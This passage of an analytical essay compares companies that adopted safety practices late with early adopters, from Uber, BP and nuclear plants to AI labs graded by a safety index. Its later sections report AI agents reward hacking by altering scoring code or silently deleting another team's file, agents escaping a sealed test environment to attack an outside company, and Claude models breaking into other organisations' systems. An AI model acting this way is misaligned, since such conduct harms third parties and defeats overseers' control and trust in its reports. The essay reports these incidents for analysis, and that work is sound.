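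Changing the organization took longer. Uber hired an experienced safety manager to run a new department and moved training and operational safety into it, away from the engineers whose cars were being tested. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Any employee could now ask the company to suspend testing. Uber also began building a safety management system, a formal way to find risks, control them and keep checking that the controls work. In May 2019 it expected to need four to five years to build the system.

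Few people outside Uber could force it to make any of these safety changes. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it praised Uber for cooperating. The federal road safety regulator invited companies to submit descriptions of their safety work but didn't require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 held permits to test self-driving cars in California. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

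Uber sold the unit in December 2020 to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with 26 percent of the company (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). The reforms had lasted two years, but the unit was under close scrutiny and testing far less ambitiously than before, so we can't know whether they would have survived a push to catch Waymo.

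One encouraging sign came after the sale. The NTSB gave the rare verdict "Exceeds Recommended Action" when it closed its recommendation that Uber finish its safety management system, according to an interview with the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that Aurora published. Sumwalt left the board in mid-2021, so this happened years before Uber's own target date. But by then the unit belonged to Aurora, which had its own managers and approach to safety. The verdict may reflect Aurora's work more than what Uber had managed to change.

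### BP watches the wrong number

BP worked hard on personal safety, preventing the slips, falls and vehicle accidents that injure one or two workers at a time. But it paid too little attention to process safety, which means keeping dangerous liquids and gases inside the equipment so that they don't burn or explode.

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge gave a false reading and an alarm failed. The liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and injured about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed deficiencies at every level of the company. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP had told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by a quarter.

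At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined BP's five US refineries and found serious process safety deficiencies at all of them. Its central finding, which Izundu quotes, was that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

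Managers can easily mistake a fall in minor injuries for a lower risk of a major accident. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year, and its equipment is in such poor condition that it can expect a major explosion every 20 years. Better gloves and handrails could halve the injuries within two years without making an explosion any less likely. The refinery would still have about a 90 percent chance of getting through those two years without one, so its managers probably wouldn't see the danger in their accident figures. A lab that adopts safety practices late might make the same mistake by tracking how often its model refuses harmful requests. Those requests are frequent and easy to count, but a better refusal rate is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage the company's own systems.

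Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007) reports that BP had already acted on some of the panel's findings by the day they came out, and promised to plan further measures. One of the panel's members became an independent monitor who reported to BP's board. Tony Hayward became chief executive in May 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe operations. The company said it spent over $1 billion on improvements at Texas City.

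Federal inspectors were able to check whether BP had kept its 2005 agreement with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the national workplace regulator, to find and repair hazards at the refinery. Four years after the agreement, they counted 270 cases in which BP had broken it, and 439 new willful violations. OSHA proposed a penalty of $87.4 million, its largest at the time. BP argued that it had kept to the agreement, but in 2010 it paid $50.6 million over the unfinished repairs and agreed to spend at least another $500 million on the refinery.

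The BP case is one of the few in which an outsider checked a company's safety promise against its equipment. Inspectors examined things like pressure relief valves. BP had spent the money and hired the experts, so checking only its budget or headcount would have suggested that it had kept its promise.

### Deepwater Horizon

By the time BP paid that penalty, a much worse accident had happened in another part of the company. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The crew had tested whether cement was sealing the well and explained away a result that should have alarmed them. Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on its personal safety record of seven years without an accident serious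 enough to keep someone off work.

The Baker panel had examined only BP's refineries, and the well belonged to its exploration business. A presidential commission found serious management failures at Transocean and at Halliburton, which supplied the cement, as well as at BP. The disaster shows that a company can apply a lesson only in the part that had the accident, which is not quite the same as BP's reforms failing. Similarly, Microsoft's two decades of work on secure code did not extend to an old login system. The equivalent at an AI lab might be one team carefully testing models before release while another gives the same models wide access to the company's internal computers.

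BP eventually put the cost of the spill at about $65 billion. It sold the Texas City refinery in 2013, so, as with Uber's unit, we can't know how long BP's reforms there would have lasted under the managers who made them.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who served on the Baker panel, came from an industry with a better record of reform. When he testified to Congress about BP, he was president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association for American nuclear companies (Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*). The nuclear industry's turning point was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979.

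A valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there realized what was wrong in time, but nobody passed the warning on to the people running Three Mile Island.

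Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, US nuclear companies already worked under a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and spent heavily on equipment, but they had neglected the people running it. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny criticized the operators' training and the industry's failure to learn from experience. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise every plant to a high standard.

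About every two years, the institute sends a team that includes staff from other nuclear companies to inspect each plant for around two weeks. The team watches operators at work, tests crews in a simulator and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It discusses the findings with the company's chief executive and doesn't publish them, but it tells other chief executives how the plants compare at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes a large part of its power to the embarrassment of doing badly in front of one's peers.

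Besides avoiding embarrassment, American nuclear companies have a financial reason to want good grades. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the institute and considers their grades when setting premiums. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had no comparable penalty in the years that King and Lenox studied.

Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because, after Three Mile Island, every nuclear company expected that another serious accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. A badly run plant in another state therefore threatened their own business, which gave competitors' staff a reason to inspect each other.

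### What the shutdowns show

In 1980, a typical American reactor had about seven unexpected automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about ten months). By the late 1990s, it had less than one. Reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect conditions outside safe limits, so each shutdown is a small sign of trouble with the equipment or how people are running it. These shutdowns are common enough to count, and they track the risk of a serious accident much more closely than BP's injury rates did.

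Reactors also went from generating about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 to around 90 percent by the early 2000s. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses nearly $1 million in sales for every day it is idle, so preventing unplanned shutdowns improved both safety and profit. An AI lab has the same incentive to prevent crashes and outages, but it may lose money by fixing a popular model that occasionally does something dangerous.

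It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. The regulator also imposed many new requirements after 1979, reactors were past their early faults, and in the 1990s some states began to open electricity markets to competition, which made an idle reactor more costly. There is also no comparison group of similar American plants that went without the institute.

The institute's pressure sometimes needed the regulator's help to work. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant. The institute's president then wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, blaming its management, and the company soon replaced its top executives. Companies probably take a private warning more seriously when the regulator has just acted against them.

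Inspections also miss things. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had never reached Three Mile Island, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimeter thick still held back the high-pressure water. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught the damage, and the owner had persuaded the regulator to let it put off an inspection. But the reactor stayed shut for two years, and the institute continued to issue its grades.

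The nuclear industry is the only one of the four cases in which late reform clearly lasted, and the conditions were unusually good. Most of the companies were regional monopolies in 1979, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a company with laxer standards, whereas an AI lab's customers can switch. The companies also knew fairly well what a dangerous reactor looked like, so inspectors from another plant could recognize one. Because the institute keeps its grades private, plant managers have less reason to hide problems, but the public has to take the institute's word for the results.

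Oil companies have found it hard to copy the nuclear industry's safety institute. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended an institute modeled on it for offshore drilling, and warned against placing the new body inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying organization. The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the API in 2011.

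### Companies missing from the record

All four cases are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes them a misleading sample. Their histories are detailed because investigators with legal powers then collected documents that no researcher could have got by asking.

Imagine 100 companies that put off safety investment. Twenty have a disaster, after which ten reform and ten close. Of the other 80 companies, 20 invest once they have caught up and 60 never do. In total 30 companies reform, but the official reports cover only the 20 that had a disaster. Someone who relied on those reports would conclude that half of late companies reform, when the true figure is 30 percent. They would also conclude that reform always takes a disaster, when 20 of the 30 reformers never had one.

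The numbers are invented, but the four cases do have this problem. It could make late reform look more or less common than it is, depending on what happened at the companies nobody investigated. If some AI company has quietly and competently raised its safety spending after catching up, there would be no inquiry from which we could learn about it.

Failed companies tend to drop out of the record as well. Uber could afford to stop testing for nine months because it had revenue from a large taxi business, but a start-up that stopped for that long might have closed. Companies that invested early in safety can drop out too. Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks, put a great deal of work into safety engineering and closed in 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that investors had shown little interest in that work. If careful companies often run out of money, comparing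 only the survivors will make early investment look less risky than it was.

A better study would start with every company in an industry at a given date, record how much each spent on safety, and follow them all. The Stanford researchers did something like this for employment models. Nobody appears to have done it for safety at technology companies.

The four cases also provide little evidence about the effect of catching up. Facebook had dominated social networking for years before it began its hiring in 2017, and BP was one of the world's largest oil companies. Most nuclear companies had no direct competitors to catch up with, and Uber never caught Waymo. Money mattered once the reforms had begun, since Facebook could add tens of thousands of people and remain very profitable. But the companies began their reforms after a scandal or a death, not because they had reached a comfortable position.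 In the nuclear and BP cases, a regulator was already in place and could check later what they had done.

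## AI companies that caught up late, compared with those that invested early

Investigators could demand internal documents after the accidents at BP and Uber. Nobody with such powers has compared the AI labs, so outsiders rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The grades are rough, but they cover both labs that invested in safety early and labs that didn't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employed safety researchers before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while Meta and xAI built up their safety work later, if at all.

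### How the index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from narrow ones, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models, to broad ones, such as whether it has a credible strategy for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The experts graded only the domains they knew well, used a fixed standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

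| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The letter grades appear to be rounded down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. In that case, a D covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so Meta gained at most 0.32 points and may have gained almost nothing, while xAI lost at least 0.35. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because both companies it overtook dropped a grade, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

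Small changes between the two editions may mean nothing, because one expert joined the panel and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. xAI's fall is large enough to take more seriously, although the new indicators probably hurt it more than most companies.

The index is also biased towards companies that publish a lot. The institute can't check whether official reports are true, and it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. A lab that did excellent safety work in private would get a bad grade. Five companies, including Meta, answered a survey that filled some of the gaps. xAI didn't answer it, though it had answered the previous one.

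Two of the indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing a 2025 statement it organized against building superintelligence. If every indicator in a domain counted equally, these two would explain at most 0.14 points of the 0.67-point gap between Meta and xAI.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
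| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The three early investors scored higher than both latecomers in every domain. But no company scored as high as a B overall, and even the leaders have gaps in basic safety work. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its own safety tests.

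### Meta's spending came before its claim

Meta is not a clean case of a lab putting off safety work until it had caught up. It published a new safety framework in April 2026, and in June it hired the team of Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist known for her work on security. Both steps came before September, when its AI chief declared Meta's newest model competitive with the frontier. Meta also delayed a Muse-based agent meant to carry out tasks for people so that staff could do more safety work.

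The order of events doesn't show which strategy Meta was following. It may have been raising its safety spending in step with its models, as it had promised. But a sensible lab that was putting off safety investment until it caught up would also start before then, because a company that expects to catch up in September has to begin recruiting by the summer. The timing may also have had little to do with Meta's position in the race, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

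The date when Meta caught up is also debatable. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, which it said matched the best closed models of the time, and in February 2025 it published its first safety framework. Then it fell behind again. If Meta had caught up by 2024, the 2025 framework could count as the late investment and everything since as a second attempt.

The experts thought Meta's new framework was an improvement. They praised its analysis of how disasters might happen, and the institute credited Meta for paying outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta had also run more tests, both internally and with outsiders. However, the experts judged the framework's treatment of chemical and biological weapons inadequate and noted that Meta had not disclosed the thresholds. The framework also gives Meta's board no power over whether to deploy a model.

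Meta's best grade was a C-, for its framework, while its work on existential safety got an F. We would expect these grades from a company that had only recently begun, because a document takes much less time to produce than a research record, but we would also expect them from decoupling. The delay to the agent is better evidence than the framework, since Meta lost time in a market where rivals already sell agents. It gives Meta at least one example in its favor on the second of the four tests, whether safety work changes decisions.

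Meta's treatment of critics is less encouraging. The experts found its whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Its D- for current harms is a poor guide to the safety of its AI models alone, because the grade partly reflects its social networks. One expert cited the $375 million verdict in New Mexico.

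None of these grades covers the period after Meta's claim. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so it probably missed the hiring of Song's team too. Evidence from the autumn is limited, but it includes a research project called HackBench. As 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, Meta's researchers assembled 169 human-checked records of AI agents cheating while doing research, for example by altering the code that scores the work. The records averaged 264 commands, and typically only one of them was the cheat. The researchers asked eight leading models to find it.

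Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. Meta's Muse Wonder came second with 61.47, and no other model reached 53. This is useful work, and Meta released the data for others to use. But the project may well have begun before September, and a lab can publish good research on cheating without letting it affect a launch. Facebook's researchers were in that position in 2021.

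### xAI after Grok 4

Elon Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in 2023. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework and promised to revise it within three months, but it missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4, which matched or beat its rivals' best models on several prominent tests, and in August it published the finished framework. From the dates alone, deferral seems to have gone as planned, because the company caught up and then published its safety framework within weeks.

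The experts thought some of the threat analysis and thresholds in xAI's framework were useful, but they found little to put it into practice. It named nobody with authority to act on the thresholds and set up no body to advise, audit or oversee. The institute concluded that no procedure links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. If a test showed that Grok could help someone build a weapon, the framework would not specify who had to do what. xAI also published no results on how well its models can do AI research, an ability that other labs test for because it could speed up development beyond anyone's control.

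The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This doesn't prove that xAI has no such team, especially since the company had stopped answering the survey, but it fits the complaints of two former employees. One spoke anonymously, and the other is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him for questioning Grok's safety, so neither account is conclusive, though the institute's finding makes both more credible.

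The harm is better documented. The experts gave xAI an F for current harms and cited reports that people had used Grok on a large scale to make sexual images of children and to undress real people, including minors, in photographs. A simple filter of the kind other companies had used for years would have stopped many of these requests. xAI had a frontier model and a great deal of money by then, so it did not fail for lack of either.

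A year after Grok 4, xAI had a worse grade than before. If Grok 4 brought xAI to parity, catching up did not make the company more careful. But xAI may never have planned to invest in safety later, so its record is weak evidence about whether deliberately putting off safety investment works.

In *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026), SpaceXAI announced its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" and published results on seven benchmarks. Grok 4.7 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on five of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on three. SpaceXAI chose the benchmarks, and both rivals have since released newer models, but by these figures the company was close to the frontier. The claim about safeguards compares Grok 4.7 with earlier versions of Grok, so it could be true even if the model's safeguards were well behind those of its rivals.

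xAI's framework came out almost two years after Anthropic's, but that gap alone doesn't make xAI late, because it was slightly quicker when measured from each company's founding. Anthropic started in early 2021 and adopted its policy in September 2023, about two years and eight months later. xAI took about two years and five months, and OpenAI took eight years. Anthropic already had a staff of safety researchers when it wrote its policy, which seems to matter more than when the policy came out.

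### Companies in China and Europe

The Chinese companies' low grades need to be interpreted separately. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks, a practice that American labs began voluntarily. Chinese companies are bound by national laws, local rules and technical standards, so they have less reason to describe their safeguards publicly. The institute gave its experts a guide to these rules so that they would not assume a company neglected safety because it had published little about it.

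The adjustment can also make a company look better than its own efforts justify. According to the institute, the Chinese firms' ratings largely reflect the government rules they operate under rather than their own leadership. It called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity" on existential risks. The three firms still differ. DeepSeek got an F, while Z.ai answered the survey and has some measures for dealing with incidents, and the experts thought Alibaba Cloud was unusually open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

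DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, though it has released a new model since. The institute picked Mistral, the French company in last place, partly to include a European company. If either company is deferring safety until it catches up, its grade reflects only the period before it has caught up, and nobody can yet say whether it will keep to the plan.

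### How often the models cheat

The index mostly measures precautions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, measures how models behave. One of its 17 benchmarks tests for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without telling anyone.

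Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version five times, and reported how often the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
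| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the index. Grok 4.7 cheated about 12 times as often as Anthropic's best models. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

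Google is an exception to the pattern. It invested in safety research earlier than almost anyone, yet one of its models came last, cheating in 63 percent of runs. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0 percent. The two differ in more than age, since Google's Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, but the contrast suggests that a company's history doesn't determine how its next model will behave. It is also mildly good news for a lab that starts late, because such a large drop within about a generation of models suggests that developers may be able to reduce cheating quickly. However, Google had experienced staff to do this, and xAI apparently has few.

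The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The result for Grok doesn't disprove xAI's claim about safeguards, which may refer to refusing dangerous requests rather than to working honestly.

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's models rank first. It publishes its results in full, though it keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

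Good results in a test don't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI had been investing in safety for most of a decade. The low rate for its newest model may partly reflect what its engineers learned from the incident, in which case a public failure again prompted the improvement.

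### Who kept the White House promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept these commitments.

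The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using only what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 percent of them. The whole group discussed the rest.

| When they signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
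| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Signing two months earlier is very unlikely to explain the first group's 24-percentage-point lead over the second, even though a critic of deferral would expect earlier signers to do better. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the commitments, which were about developing powerful models, suited the first group's business better. The second group included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is something else.

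Inflection helps to separate the two explanations. The start-up signed in July 2023 alongside much larger companies but scored 36.7 percent, below the average of the second group. The other six early signers averaged 74.4 percent. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on implementing such commitments, and none of the later signers did. Size, resources and Forum membership therefore explain the scores at least as well as the date of signing. A late signer also may not have put off safety work, since it could have had good practices for years before anyone asked it to sign.

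The study is of limited use for comparing Meta and xAI because xAI never signed. Meta signed in the first group and scored 66.7 percent, level with Amazon and ahead of every later signer, but it had only a D in the index a year later. The two measures assess different things, but Meta's case suggests that an early promise is weak evidence of lasting investment.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, though some may have withheld information for security reasons. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score at 83.3 percent, failed that question, as did Anthropic.

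### The early investors loosen their pledges to stop

The early investors have been least reliable on their most demanding promise, which was to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous and they couldn't make it safe. Several labs had said or implied that they would do this, but according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped such pledges.

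Anthropic replaced its implied promise to pause alone with conditions that depend partly on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. The experts thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also regressed. One expert blamed Anthropic in particular, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

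Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But each would do so only if other leading companies in the United States and China stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. The proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

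This is roughly what the race models predict, because having been careful in the past doesn't reduce the competitive disadvantage a lab faces if it slows down alone. A conditional promise may be better than an unconditional one that nobody believes, provided rivals can see whether the conditions hold.

Investing early does not make every safety practice equally likely to last. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ during the months in which it gave up its implied pledge, and it kept testing its models and publishing more about them than its rivals did. Those practices cost money but don't require a lab to let a competitor pass. Keeping an unconditional promise to stop does require that, and labs with years of safety work found it no easier than a latecomer would.

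Early investors still accept some losses for the sake of safety. Anthropic held back Mythos, its bug-finding model, because the model could exploit bugs without human help as well as find them, and later released a successor with safeguards. It also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The experts still criticized Anthropic's other military work, and the company had dropped an earlier ban on military use, as had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

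The power to refuse a launch is also weak at the labs that invested early. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model had finished only after "some period of broad internal use" by staff. A lab that starts late and copies these arrangements would also copy their weaknesses.

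### Too few companies to settle it

If we count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as early investors and Meta and xAI as late ones, all three early investors outrank both latecomers in the index. This is the strongest result possible with five companies split this way. But any of ten pairs could fill the bottom two places, so the latecomers would do so one time in ten even if the timing of investment made no difference. The result therefore isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level.

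Adding the other four companies would enlarge the sample but weaken the comparison, because they haven't clearly caught up, they work under different laws, and three of them are hard to grade from public documents.

The five labs also aren't independent, so in effect there are fewer than five separate cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought their views on safety with them. Labs hire each other's staff and read each other's research, so a latecomer's record partly reflects what the labs that invested early published. Their promises to pause now also depend on one another.

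We also don't know whether starting early caused the better results. Anthropic's founders set up the company because they were worried about AI, and that worry would tend to make them invest early and keep investing. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, but xAI did not build a well-staffed safety team. Differences in what leaders were willing to fund could explain most of the gap, even if timing had no effect.

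Of the two latecomers, Meta may be the more informative case. The index provides a baseline from before Meta claimed to have caught up, and later editions will use many of the same indicators. If Meta's grades rise while its models stay near the frontier, that will be evidence in favor of late investment, especially if its governance and risk assessment improve as well as its framework. xAI's grades have already fallen once since it released a model that rivaled the best.

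## How a catch-up commitment could be checked

People outside Meta can follow its grades from now on, but they can't tell whether it has kept its promise, because Meta never gave a figure. To check a catch-up commitment, people need to know what the lab will provide, from what date, and who may inspect it. Among the major labs, OpenAI's 2023 pledge probably came closest to specifying all this, but people still disagree about what it meant.

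### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Ten months later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

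According to Fortune's sources, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a lab could put off safety work while keeping a promise to fund it.

The differences are large when a lab is growing. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power when it makes its pledge and doubles that amount every year. Over four years it will have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 unit-years in total.

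| Reading of the pledge | Computing power for safety over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the lab has each year | 300 unit-years | 20% |
| 20% of the original stock, every year | 80 unit-years | 5.3% |
| 5% of the original stock, every year | 20 unit-years | 1.3% |

In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was more generous than the original pledge in that it was no longer limited to computing power secured by July 2023. But it was also easier to meet, because it covered safety work of every kind, which might include training a chatbot to turn down rude requests.

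OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would let an outsider show whether it has kept or broken the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so it could still argue that it has time.

### What outsiders can see

Besides inputs such as staff and computing power, a commitment could cover authority (who can stop a release), results (how models do in outside tests, and what goes wrong) and persistence (whether the practice is still in place years later).

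| What to check | Who can see it | How a lab could satisfy only the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Managers, and to some extent the cloud companies that supply processors | Relabel product work as safety, fill the team with beginners, or deliver most of the money late |
| Authority | Executives, directors and safety staff | Appoint an officer who never objects |
| Results | Outside testers for released models, but mostly the lab itself for incidents | Choose easy tests or search for incidents carelessly |
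| Persistence | Anyone for published rules, but only staff for daily practice | Rewrite the rules before they apply |

Labs already keep most of the records needed to check how much computing power goes to safety, because they have to schedule their processors. The hard part is deciding which work counts as safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. A reviewer could handle this by checking a sample of jobs. Suppose a lab claims that safety gets 20 percent of its computing power, and the reviewer randomly picks 200 of the jobs labeled as safety, with bigger jobs more likely to be picked. If 60 turn out to be product work, the true share is about 14 percent, and probably between 13 and 15.

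Authority leaves less evidence to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting a deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, though several companies have since weakened theirs. The nine common elements METR identified in the frameworks do not include a minimum level of staff or computing power.

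A written condition also doesn't show that anybody will act on it. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, staff had the information but not the power to act on it, and the public learned of this only from a newspaper. Reading the warnings that staff wrote and seeing what happened next would be a better check than counting canceled launches, which are rare.

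An oversight body doesn't always use its powers. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the August 2026 report. The trustees may have seen no need for a review, but an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason.

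Incidents are the results that labs most easily miss. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of security tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of records. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. The episode also suggests that having to show records to an outsider such as METR can improve a lab's own search, even before the outsider reads anything.

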